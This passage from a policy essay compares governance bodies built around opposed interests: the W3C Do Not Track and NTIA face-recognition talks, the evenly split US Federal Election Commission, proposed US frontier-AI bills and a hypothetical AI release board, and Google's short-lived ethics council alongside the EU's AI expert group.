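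Mueller argues that a global AI body would have no leverage because AI has no root zone, and he finds the idea of a common institution laughable because the interests involved are so far apart. His conclusion may not hold within a single country, where a law could supply the leverage that ICANN gets from controlling the root zone. If the law required the developer on the imaginary release board to get the board's approval before selling its model, the developer would have a strong reason to stay and negotiate. Without such a law, it could leave the first time it lost a vote and release the model anyway.

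## Talks on web tracking and face recognition between industry and privacy groups

Advertising companies had that freedom to leave when they joined privacy groups in 2011 to write a standard for Do Not Track, a browser signal that a user does not want to be tracked across websites. They met in a working group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes technical standards for the web but, unlike ICANN, has no contracts that oblige companies to follow its decisions. From December 2013 the US Commerce Department ran similar talks on commercial face recognition. Both processes sought voluntary rules by consensus, and in both, privacy groups asked companies to give up practices they already used or hoped to adopt.

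### A signal that sites could ignore

A browser with Do Not Track switched on adds "DNT: 1" to each request it sends for a page, image or advert. The company that receives the request decides whether to honour the signal, which doesn't block anything itself. The working group had to specify how browsers should send the signal and what a company must do to honour it.

In April 2012, sixty people met in Washington for three days to discuss web tracking. Mozilla's *Zeroing in on DNT:1* (2012) reports that the mood was good and that participants came from browser makers, many other industries, privacy groups, universities and policy circles in the United States and Europe. But Tene and Hughes (2014), who interviewed people from all sides, suggest in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* that the cost of taking part may have favoured members with more money.

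Advertisers seemed willing to accept the signal at first. At a White House event in February 2012, the Digital Advertising Alliance, which runs the industry's self-regulation, promised to add browser signals to its opt-out system and expected to do so within nine months. The chairs of the W3C working group recorded this promise and much of the later dispute in the *Explanatory Memorandum for Working Group Decision* (2013).

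### Two meanings of "tracking"

Many advertisers understood Do Not Track as "do not target", meaning they would stop choosing adverts based on a person's browsing but would still collect the data. Privacy groups wanted "do not collect". Justin Brookman, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, thought both sides had made real concessions and at least agreed that the signal would turn off targeting. In June 2013 the alliance proposed an alternative to the chairs' draft, and its text dropped even the commitment to turn off targeting.

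| | Chairs' draft | Advertisers' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as tracking | Keeping or using records that can be tied to a user or device after the page has loaded | Keeping or using a list of the unrelated sites that a user or device visited |
| A profile showing that someone wants a new car | Counts | Doesn't count once the company deletes the web addresses behind it |
| Adverts based on that profile | Not allowed | Allowed |
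| Cookies that identify one browser | Only for a few listed purposes, and only if no reasonable alternative exists | No specific limit |

Shane Wiley of Yahoo explained that under the advertisers' version, a company could delete the list of pages someone had visited but remember that cookie number 1234 had an interest score of 4 in off-road vehicles and 14 in buying flowers. It could then show that person adverts for flowers and claim to be honouring Do Not Track.

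A compromise had been available since June 2012, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla and Stanford researchers proposed sorting users into groups of at least 1,024 people. Companies could aim adverts at a group without being able to identify anyone in it. Advertisers were open to targeting groups but refused to give up the cookies that identify individual browsers. As late as July 2013, the chairs thought a similar approach might win support from both sides.

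### Who chose the setting?

On 31 May 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal unless the user turned it off. The group agreed in June that browsers should not do this. In the final technical document, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, Fielding and Singer (2019) explain that companies will treat the signal as a user's preference only if they believe the user chose it deliberately. This is fair, although most people had not deliberately chosen to be tracked either.

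The setting mattered because few people had used the industry's existing opt-out. Brookman put the number at under two million in a country of more than 300 million. By July 2013, Mike Zaneis of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, reported that its members were receiving Do Not Track signals from 20–25% of users and expected about 50% soon. He said the industry had once been prepared to treat the signal as an opt-out, but that this was "no longer tenable". Wiley blamed antivirus programs, routers and browser add-ons that could switch the signal on without asking the user. A Mozilla representative asked for published evidence, and the chairs concluded that the extent of the problem was unclear.

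Tene and Hughes think Microsoft's decision may have been the "death knell" for talks that were already stagnating, and it did give advertisers a good argument. But most companies still didn't honour the signal after Microsoft abandoned the default in 2015. It seems more likely that the industry's early offer depended on few people taking it up.

### Both sides walk out

On 15 July 2013 the chairs chose the June draft as the basis for further work. Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla supported it. However, one of the chairs, the law professor Peter Swire, had prepared that draft with W3C staff and was now helping to judge it against the advertisers' text. Fielding, who worked for Adobe, complained that the chairs had weighed the objections to the advertisers' text but not those to their own. The chairs had good reasons to reject a version of Do Not Track that allowed targeted adverts, but an arbiter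 should avoid judging a draft he helped prepare.

Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had helped invent the signal, resigned two weeks later. He counted 10 meetings in person, 78 conference calls and 7,148 emails in his letter to the group, *Resignation from the Tracking Protection Working Group* (Mayer, 2013). The original deadline had been January 2012. Brookman replied that this was the wrong time to leave because the chairs had just taken the biggest step towards a resolution in two years.

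Swire soon left too, to join a White House review of intelligence. On 17 September the Digital Advertising Alliance withdrew, complaining that Swire had rejected its ideas "out of hand" and that the group still had not defined tracking. Swire replied by listing the meetings and calls devoted to the alliance's proposals, but he no longer saw a workable path to a standard that both camps would actively support. Both letters appear in an email thread with Jaffe (2013), W3C's chief executive. The alliance lost little by leaving, because its own opt-out programme continued and two of its member associations stayed in the group.

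W3C then appointed co-chairs from opposite camps, Brookman and Carl Cargill of Adobe, to serve with Matthias Schunter of Intel. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that took part, reported that Brookman and Schunter wanted to finish a Do Not Track tool first and return to the other issues later. This got the group moving again. The members eventually agreed to define tracking as collecting data about someone's activity in different contexts and using it outside the context it came from. They also agreed on exceptions. Under the final rules, described in *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), companies could still keep data for billing, security, fixing faults and limiting how often a person sees the same advert.

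All the major browsers could send the signal by 2018, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018). But the technical standard didn't require anyone to obey the signal, and too few companies adopted the separate compliance rules. W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019, citing the lack of adoption (Jia, 2019). Apple removed the signal from Safari the next month. The signal could even harm privacy, because sites can combine it with other settings to recognise a particular browser, according to University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020). The long argument over the meaning of "tracking" had delayed the standard, but settling it gave companies no reason to comply.

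### Face recognition on a public street

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, convened talks to turn the Obama administration's privacy principles into a voluntary code of conduct for companies that use face recognition.

The talks broke down over consent. Privacy groups wanted companies to ask people before identifying them. In June 2015, they tried to find one situation in which everyone agreed this was necessary. They chose an extreme case, in which a company that someone has never heard of follows them along a public street and identifies them by name. The industry representatives would not agree even to that. According to Mintz's *Recognizable Faces Disappear* (2015), they could not accept any concrete scenario that required consent.

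Nine organisations withdrew from the talks on 16 June, after 16 months of meetings. They included the American Civil Liberties Union, EFF, Consumer Watchdog and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They didn't believe the talks would produce adequate protection. In EFF's *Privacy Advocates Statement on NTIA Facial Recognition Process* (2015), they pointed out that people can change a password but not the dimensions of their face.

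*Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (2015) argued for the Consumer Federation of America that the process was flawed from the beginning because companies had "no incentive" to accept limits on their business. Government Executive's *Groups Boycott Administration's Facial Recognition Talk* (2015) reported that NTIA was disappointed but thought the talks had made good progress, partly thanks to the privacy advocates, and promised to continue with whoever wanted to attend.

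Alvaro Bedoya, who ran a privacy centre at Georgetown University, noted that most leading companies already left face recognition off until a customer turned it on, yet their trade associations wanted weaker rules, according to CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*. He attributed the companies' caution partly to state laws. Illinois, for example, has required written consent for collecting face scans since 2008. A trade association has to keep all its members happy, including those that might later want to do more with face recognition, so its delegate may be harder to bargain with than most of the companies it represents. Seating individual companies might have produced a better result.

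The remaining participants finished their document on 15 June 2016. It encourages companies to be open about how they collect and use face data, to manage the data properly and to give people some opportunity to control how it is shared, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Facial Recognition Guidelines Issued by NTIA and Approved by IBIA* (2016). But NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* leaves each company to decide how to apply the guidelines, on the ground that detailed practices would not suit so many different uses, so a company could follow them without changing much. The Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) dismissed the document as "scant guidance for businesses and no real protection for individuals".

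The walkout didn't stop the document, but it limited what anyone could claim for it. NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the official record, attributes the document to "a group of stakeholders" who reached consensus. By leaving, the privacy groups gave up their chance to improve the text, but they probably lost little, since the companies' representatives had already refused the most modest request for consent.

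### Who could afford to wait

In both cases, without an agreement the companies could carry on as before, which suited them. Prolonging the talks took only some of their lawyers' time, while each month of delay was another month of the practices the privacy groups were trying to prevent.

A credible threat of legislation can give a company reason to accept a voluntary deal. Suppose an advertising company earns $100 million a year from tracking, spread evenly over its users. If 2% of them send the signal, honouring it costs $2 million, and if 50% do, it costs $50 million. Suppose too that a law would cost the company $60 million and that a voluntary deal would prevent one. If 2% of users send the signal, the company should accept the deal when it thinks the chance of a law is above about 3%. If 50% do, the chance would have to be above about 83%.

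The advertisers' behaviour roughly fits this. They made their most generous promise at the White House in 2012, when the Federal Trade Commission was pressing for Do Not Track and few people used the industry's opt-out. Over the next 18 months, the number of Do Not Track signals rose and Congress passed no privacy law, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The advertisers had one other reason to negotiate, since browser makers could block their cookies. But the chairs noted that advertisers were already responding to such blocking with tracking methods that didn't need cookies.

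A law also has to address the specific issue in dispute. By the time the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, W3C had extended the group's work to see whether Do Not Track could help websites manage the consent that the law requires. Few websites were interested, since the law didn't oblige them to accept a browser signal. *What Rules the Internet?* (Rossi, 2020) describes how many services that collect consent for websites instead follow a framework written by the Interactive Advertising Bureau. This trade association had negotiated with the privacy groups at W3C, but it didn't need their agreement to write its own framework.

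### California makes a signal binding

California's privacy law gives residents the right to stop businesses from selling their personal data, and websites must recognise a browser signal as a way of using that right. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored such signals.

The law at first put no duty on browser makers, as BCLP's *How the California Opt Me Out Act Will Impact the AdTech Ecosystem* (2025) explains. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an act that requires every browser to offer a setting that sends the signal from 1 January 2027. A reasonable person must be able to find the setting easily, according to Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025). Browser makers won't be liable if a website ignores the signal (IAPP, *California governor signs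 new law requiring in-browser opt-out preference signal*). So at the end of 2026 websites have to honour the signal, but only some browsers can send it. In the meantime, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California’s Opt Me Out Act* (2026) tells residents how to look for the setting.

This is less than the privacy groups wanted at W3C. Only Californians have the right, and a website may still collect plenty of data for its own use. But a company can no longer avoid the duty by refusing to agree on a definition of tracking or by leaving the talks.

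### Were the talks useful to legislators?

One could argue that failed talks still help legislators by showing them where the disagreement lies and which exceptions a law would need. The privacy groups made a similar point about face recognition in U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* (2016), where they found "one good thing" in the final document, that it strengthened the case for a law. The advertisers' association also thought it had learned from 28 months of discussion, according to Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*.

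The W3C group worked out in detail how the rules for a site that a user means to visit should differ from those for an advertising company hidden on the page, and left a public record that any legislator's staff could use. But the main dispute was clear very early. In March 2012, six months after the group first met, the Federal Trade Commission called for a system that was enforceable, covered everyone who tracks users and limited data collection as well as adverts. The next seven years mostly added proof that companies would not do this voluntarily.

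Talks can also give officials an excuse to wait. Mayer told Tene and Hughes that multistakeholder processes are popular "because it's so easy to call for" one, and that nobody who does so has to take a position. The W3C group missed one deadline after another from January 2012 to July 2013, and each time the companies could carry on as before. Legislators could get the benefit of talks with less delay by setting a deadline and deciding beforehand what rule will apply if there is no agreement by then.

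## The evenly divided US Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the limits and disclosure rules for money in US federal elections. Unlike the hosts of the talks on web tracking and face recognition, it has legal powers to investigate and seek fines. Under the rules Congress set, it can use those powers only if four of the commission's six members agree, and no party may hold more than three seats. If the members split three to three over a complaint, the accused goes unpunished.

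### Why Congress divided the seats

Before the Watergate scandal, two officials of Congress and the Comptroller General collected campaign reports and passed suspected violations to the Justice Department. After the 1972 election they referred about 7,100 cases, according to the FEC's history of the law, and few reached a court. Investigators then found illegal corporate gifts and secret funds in President Nixon's re-election campaign, and in 1974 Congress created the FEC.

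Congress wanted an enforcer that couldn't ignore violations, but feared one that a president could turn against its members. It first let its leaders appoint four of the six commissioners. The Supreme Court struck that down in 1976, so Congress let the president nominate all six, subject to Senate approval. Congress required four votes for enforcement so that each action would be, in a House committee's words, "the product of a mature and considered judgment".

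Presidents have usually accepted the other party's choices for its seats. The commissioners have no legal duty to obey the leaders who recommended them, so they are not quite delegates. Still, politicians who run for office are choosing the people who police their campaigns. This arrangement guards against capture by one party, but it does little for a minor party or an independent candidate when Democrats and Republicans want the same thing.

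Anyone can file a complaint. The agency's lawyers study it and make a recommendation. Four commissioners must then find "reason to believe" that someone broke the law before a full investigation can begin. Four must agree again to find probable cause, and again to sue. A tie at any of these stages can end the case.

### How often the commissioners tie

Ties were once rare. Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, reported in 2017 that commissioners had deadlocked on 2.9% of substantive enforcement votes in 2006 and on about 30% in 2016. The Congressional Research Service found ties in about 13% of the enforcement matters it examined from 2008 and 2009. In 2019 the agency told a House committee that commissioners had split at least once in about half of the enforcement matters they had discussed in closed session since 2012.

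These figures don't form a single series, because some count votes and others count cases, which can each involve many votes. Ravel also belonged to one of the two sides. But all the counts indicate a rise, and it is much too large for the choice of method to explain.

FEC commissioners rarely tie on routine matters. The agency fines campaigns for late reports by a published formula and settles many small matters through a separate programme. Its defenders include these votes when they say that commissioners usually agree. If commissioners unanimously approved 300 late-filing fines and deadlocked on 30 of 100 contested complaints, they would have deadlocked on 7.5% of all their cases, but on 30% of those that required much judgement. The second figure is the better guide to how a divided board would handle an important AI model.

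The structure alone can't explain the increase, since the commission had the same six seats and four-vote rule in 2006. A more sceptical group of Republican commissioners arrived in 2008, and from 2010 court rulings allowed much more outside spending, which raised new questions about who had to disclose donors. More recently Dara Lindenbaum, a Democrat, has sometimes voted with the Republicans, for example to let campaigns coordinate door-to-door canvassing with outside groups. One member willing to vote with the other party can end a deadlock, although in that case the result was looser regulation.

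### A complaint that ran out of time

In 2011 Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, complained about the Commission on Hope, Growth and Opportunity, a private group that had paid for adverts in the 2010 congressional elections. CREW argued that the advertiser should have registered as a political committee, which would have meant disclosing its donors.

The commissioners initially agreed to investigate. By the time the agency's lawyers recommended going further, in 2015, the group had dissolved and had no money, and its lawyer had resigned. The five-year limit for seeking penalties had also expired or was about to. The commissioners split three to three, which ended the case. Those who voted against proceeding said the case was no longer worth the agency's effort.

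That view was reasonable in 2015, but only because the case had taken four years. A group that intends to exist for a single election can spend its money and close before the FEC finishes the case. An AI regulator would have even less time, because a developer can replace a model within months.

CREW sued. Courts can overturn a dismissal that is "contrary to law". A tie produces no majority opinion, so courts in effect treat the reasons of the three commissioners who voted against enforcement as the agency's. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that judges couldn't review the dismissal, because those commissioners had relied on their discretion over which cases to pursue. The court extended this in 2021 to a case in which the commissioners had mostly argued about the law and mentioned discretion only briefly. Dissenting judges objected that a few words about discretion could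 now prevent courts from reviewing a legal error.

Democratic commissioners found that ties could also work in their favour. When a complainant sues the FEC because a tie blocked enforcement, the agency needs four votes to defend itself too, and in 2018 Ellen Weintraub announced that she would stop voting to do so in some cases. If a court rules against the undefended FEC and the agency still doesn't act, the law lets the complainant sue the accused directly.

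### Nineteen months without a quorum

In early 2025 two Republican commissioners resigned and President Trump fired Weintraub, which left three members, one short of the quorum needed to do business. Another Republican, Trey Trainor, left five months later to run for Congress. Only two members remained, Democrats Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*).

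An earlier loss of quorum ended in December 2020 when the Senate confirmed three commissioners, according to Garrett (2023) in *Federal Election Commission*. No previous lapse had lasted as long as this one. Staff kept publishing campaign reports and flagging excessive contributions, but the agency could not open investigations, issue fines, write rules or hold public meetings, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). When a Democratic campaign group sued over the delay in handling its complaint, the agency filed a *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026) with the court. Broussard (2026) wrote in *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, "Optimally, the Commission should have six commissioners, but we'll take four."

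Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026. Democratic senators objected that he had not acted on the candidate their leader had submitted months earlier (Office of Sen. Alex Padilla's *Letter to President Trump re FEC Nominations*, 2026). The nominations then stalled through most of the midterm campaign. A Senate committee advanced them on a party-line vote on 1 December (Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, 2026), and the full Senate was due to vote on the evening of 7 December. By then more than 300 cases were waiting, about a third of them close to the five-year limit.

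With Stow and Woodson, the commission would have two members from each party. It could act again, but only unanimously, so each commissioner would have a veto. If one resigned or Trump fired one, the agency would shut down again, as IVN's *No Referee in the Midterms* also points out.

### Paralysis or protection?

Caroline Hunter, a former Republican commissioner, attributed the stalemates to the commission's bipartisan structure. Weintraub and Trevor Potter, another former Republican commissioner, blamed some Republicans' lack of interest in enforcing the law, whichever party the candidate came from, according to The New York Times' *The Senate confirmed three people to the Federal Election Commission*. If Weintraub and Potter are right, many ties come from disagreement over how much to regulate political spending rather than from commissioners protecting their own party's candidates. In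 that case, members who want less regulation have no reason to compromise, because a tie already gives them what they want.

Supporters of the split, including the former Republican chairman Bradley Smith, reply that an agency with a partisan majority could investigate the other side's candidates in the middle of a campaign. Even an investigation that finds nothing costs money and produces bad headlines. Under the four-vote rule, neither party can open an investigation without the vote of at least one commissioner from outside the party.

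It is hard to measure how many abusive cases the rule has prevented, since nobody records prosecutions that never began. But if an election regulator needed only a bare majority to act, a president who can fire commissioners and appoint only allies could do a lot of damage through it. The drawback is that the rule protects guilty campaigns as much as innocent ones.

Congress could keep the protection that an even split provides, and reduce its drawbacks, by changing the effect of a tie early in a case. The For the People Act, which the House passed in 2019 and 2021 but the Senate did not, would have let the agency's chief lawyer open an investigation unless a majority of commissioners objected. Commissioners would still have had to vote for a penalty, so a tie would have let the agency collect the facts without punishing anyone. The bill would also have cut the commission to five members,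 with no more than two from one party, so at least one had to be independent. Republicans saw this as an attempt to take over the agency, because control would depend on who the president thought was independent.

### Other divided commissions, and *Trump v. Slaughter*

Most US commissions have an odd number of seats, and the law limits the president's party to a bare majority. Of 33 full-time boards and commissions, 23 have some rule of this kind, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence*.

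Such rules would achieve little if presidents filled the other party's seats with people who secretly agreed with them. Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel tested whether this happened in *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), using data on 578 appointees to 23 agencies. They found that the rules did change who served, and that the effect had grown as conservatives left the Democratic Party and liberals left the Republican Party. In an earlier study, Daniel Ho found that party-balance rules also affected how members of the Federal Communications Commission voted.

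Evidence about final decisions is thinner, since two minority members on a commission of five still lose when the other three vote together. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, argues in *Why the Minority Party Matters for Independent Agencies* that minority members have significant influence even when outvoted. Research on lone judges on appeals courts, where a dissenter can alert a higher court, makes this plausible. But a dissenting commissioner needs someone outside the agency to act on the warning, and must stay in office long enough to give it.

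The second condition became much less secure on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had fired two Democrats from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Trump claimed none of these. The Court held, by six votes to three, that this limit was unconstitutional. It reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power, which belongs to the president, so the president must be able to remove the people who use it.

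The president can now probably also remove members of dozens of other commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the court let governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection from removal. The law that created the FEC never explicitly limited the removal of its members, so they were already in a weaker position.

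The justices did not strike down party limits, but a rule that no more than three of five members may come from one party doesn't require a president to appoint anyone from the other. In March 2025 the White House press secretary answered "No" when asked whether Trump would appoint Democrats to such bodies, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Partnership for Public Service found that nearly 40% of the commissions with balance rules have no Democratic members. Before the ruling, a contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog predicted that the court would let a president ignore the limits.

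The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond by requiring a quorum or a supermajority, so that a commission couldn't act without a member of the minority party. The FEC already has both rules. Its experience suggests that they stop a president from using the agency against opponents, but not from keeping it inactive by firing the minority members or just leaving seats empty.

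### Six members and four votes

If the imaginary release board had six members and the FEC's four-vote rule, it could split three to three over whether to release a model or hold it back. Congress could write the law in two ways.

| Members for release, and against | Release unless four vote to stop it | Release only if four vote to approve it |
|---|---|---|
| 4–2, 5–1 or 6–0 | Released | Released |
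| 3–3 | Released | Blocked |
| 2–4, 1–5 or 0–6 | Blocked | Blocked |

The two laws differ only when the board ties. If members voted independently and each was equally likely to vote either way, the board would tie 31% of the time (20 of the 64 possible combinations of votes). But people with opposed interests don't vote that way. If the developer and its two allies always vote for release and the other three always vote against, every vote is a tie, and Congress has in practice decided every case in advance.

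Vacancies make the default even more important, because the number of votes required stays at four. If five members vote at random, there is a 63% chance that neither side reaches four votes. With four members the chance is 88%, and with three it is 100%.

This has already happened at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. In 2014 it had four members instead of five, and they split two to two over an auction that set about $3 billion in payments to New England's power plants. The prices took effect anyway, because the law lets them do so unless the commission acts within 60 days. An appeals court later ruled that it couldn't review the result because the commission had not made a decision. In 2018 Congress changed the law to let people challenge prices that take effect through a tie.

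A seventh, neutral member would prevent ties on the release board. If all seven vote, one side must get at least four votes, so the default for ties no longer matters. The neutral member would decide every case in which the other six are evenly split, so the two sides would argue over who appoints that person. If the president does, the president may control the board. If four of the six members have to agree on a name, both sides can trust the choice, but the side that benefits from ties has a reason to reject every candidate. The law could let a court choose if the six miss a deadline. It would also need to provide a substitute for the neutral member, because an absence or abstention would make ties possible again.

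Where ties remain possible, the default should depend on which mistake would cost more. Suppose a two-month delay costs the developer and its customers $100 million, and releasing without the delay could allow an attack on hospitals that costs $5 billion. A tie should then block the release if the chance of such an attack is above 2%. The members will disagree about that chance, so Congress would have to judge it for them.

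### Three bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate the most capable AI models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). They differ in what happens if the government doesn't act.

| Proposal | How it would work | If the regulator does nothing |
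|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations check models; no binding federal safety standards | The model can be released |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations check models; the government must approve each release | The model stays off the market |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators work inside companies; models must meet federal standards; the commerce secretary can block a release | A model that meets the standards can be released |

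None of these regulators would resemble the FEC. The SAFE AI Act would give the power to block models to the commerce secretary, a member of the president's cabinet. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft in which the secretary would also appoint the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing office. A regulator run by one person can't deadlock, but that person can still ignore a case, with no colleague from the other side to object.

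Under the FRONTIER and SAFE AI Acts, inaction would mostly favour developers. A secretary who disliked regulation could let every model through without having to defend a decision. The SAFE AI Act's federal standards would limit this, but most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, little except the secretary's emergency orders could stop companies from releasing models until mid-2028. Its sponsors could reduce the problem by requiring the secretary to publish and explain a decision on each model before its release.

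The MONITOR Act would give the government the opposite temptation. An official who wanted to punish a company could leave its application unanswered. A deadline would help, but the bill would have to specify what happens when it passes. Automatic approval would let dangerous models through if the regulator were understaffed, and automatic refusal would make the deadline useless. The bill could instead let the company ask a court to order a decision within days, while the model stays off the market.

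Congress might want to protect any of these regulators from the White House by giving it a board like the FEC's. If that board went 19 months without a quorum, no company could lawfully release a new frontier model during that time under the MONITOR Act's approval rule. Under either of the other two bills, the federal government would be unable to stop a release. State regulators could still step in, since none of the three bills overrides stronger state laws.

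## Google's AI ethics council and the European Union's AI drafting bodies

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council had no power to stop an AI model, so it could not deadlock over one. Google announced the council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April, before its first meeting. The European Union brought opponents into its rule-making in two ways. From 2018 to 2020, companies, academics and civil society groups sat together on an expert group. In 2024 and 2025, about a thousand people commented on a code of practice while independent chairs wrote the text.

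### Eight advisers for Google

Google wanted outside views on hard questions such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members:

- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa
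- Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath who works on AI ethics
- William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of Trumbull, a drone company
- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank
- De Kai, a language technology researcher at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology

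The council's eight members were to meet four times in 2019, and Google planned to publish a summary of their discussions. Google had picked the members, who would serve in a personal capacity and have no vote on company decisions. The council was therefore closer to a panel of experts with varied politics than to a body whose members represent opposed interests.

Bryson (2019) writes in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that the council's members were going to spend a whole day testing Google's draft policy on face recognition. Google told Bryson that it had looked for people who knew things its staff didn't, would criticise bluntly, and would still change their minds when they learned something new. These criteria were sensible, but Google did not publish them when it announced the members' names.

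### The campaign against James

On 1 April Google employees published an open letter, reprinted by Gizmodo, demanding James's removal. They called her anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant, and argued that a seat on the council "elevates and endorses her views". They pointed out that some AI systems already fail to recognise trans people, and asked Google to put representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of its decisions. The signatories therefore wanted critics from the groups that AI was most likely to harm, and did not object to outside critics as such.

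By that evening 855 employees and 143 other people had signed, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). The number of employees who signed later reached almost 2,500.

James replied in a newspaper article, *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (James, 2019). She rejected the accusations as character assassination and said she had looked forward to testing her thinking with members who might disagree. But she also wrote that the Heritage Foundation relied on Google's search engine and YouTube to reach people and worried about reports of Google suppressing conservative voices, and that the invitation had reassured her. James and her critics both treated the seat as recognition for a political camp, even though Google's rule said members spoke for themselves.

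Critics objected to Gibbens more for her business interests than for her opinions. Her company, Trumbull, develops autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had earlier protested against Google's work on AI for analysing military drone images. Some AI researchers called on Google to remove Gibbens too, according to The Logic's *Google's brand new AI ethics council is already falling apart*, but the staff letter named only James.

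Acquisti had already declined the invitation on 30 March, saying the council was not "the right forum" for work on fairness and inclusion. He didn't say whether James was the reason. Floridi called the choice of James a "grave error" and asked Google to remove her, but stayed on to argue against her views, as Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) and The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019) report. Bryson also wanted to stay and try to persuade her.

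Google then closed the whole council. It said only that the council "can't function as we wanted" in "the current environment", and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions. The company neither defended its choice of James nor admitted a mistake, and Bryson was disappointed that nobody at Google could explain a decision it had presumably made carefully.

### Would the council have worked without James?

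Other critics thought the council was badly designed, regardless of who sat on it. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, complained that Google had not explained how it chose the members or what it hoped they would achieve. She also doubted that four meetings a year could influence products that change so quickly. Sam Gregory, of the human rights group Witness, wanted any such group to have the authority to reject projects. Patrick Lin, a philosopher, noted that an ethics council had only one philosopher, although Bryson replies that Google never meant it to be an ethics board.

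The members had also agreed to join without knowing who their colleagues would be, which Ellen Pao, the founder of the diversity group Project Include, called a huge mistake. Floridi didn't know the other names in advance, and Bryson eventually received them by email but was too busy to look them up straight away. If Google had shown everyone the full list before they accepted, Acquisti could have declined in private and Floridi could have raised the objection to James's appointment before the announcement.

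Google could have fixed the council's design without settling the argument about who deserved a seat. If it had chosen a conservative economist with no record on trans rights instead of James, the staff letter would have lost its main argument, but the council would still have had four meetings, no published selection criteria and no power. If Google had kept James and given the council a veto over its products, that would have answered Gregory's complaint about authority, but employees would have had even more reason to object to James.

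Meg Leta Jones, of Georgetown University, went furthest, arguing that companies should empower "antagonism" instead of setting up friendly partnerships. Bryson thought that Google had found outspoken critics and that the public would be less safe without them, and cited the study of Wikipedia in which politically mixed teams wrote better articles. But those editors could change the text, while Google's advisers could only advise the company. The council failed for lack of legitimacy before it ever met, so nobody can say how good its advice would have been. Google's own employees, whose cooperation the company needed, were among those who rejected it.

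### Companies and consumer groups on one EU panel

The European Commission's expert group on AI lasted much longer than Google's council and contained a clearer conflict of interest. The Commission set it up in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment, as Smuha (2019) explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who was in the group, presented a slide at the European Parliament that divides its 52 experts into 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society (Metzinger, 2019).

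Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, count lobbying associations as industry and so find 26 industry representatives, half of the group. Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told them that industry dominated the group. The software company SAP, for example, had an employee in the group and belonged to a lobbying association with a seat. The group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, also sat on SAP's supervisory board. The group had no academic specialist in data protection.

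Metzinger's job was to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He shared it with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, so one of the two people responsible came from industry. After several workshops they proposed four:

- research on autonomous weapons
- scoring of citizens, as in China
- automatic identification of people by their faces
- AI systems that hide what they are

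According to Metzinger, many of the industry members then pressed the group to remove the term "red lines" from the whole document. The final guidelines of April 2019 also left out "non-negotiable", and described "concerns" and "tensions" that developers should weigh up and document. The change mattered to anyone who might face automatic identification in the street, because a developer has to obey a ban but can satisfy a duty to weigh up a concern by writing down why it went ahead.

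### What the other members said

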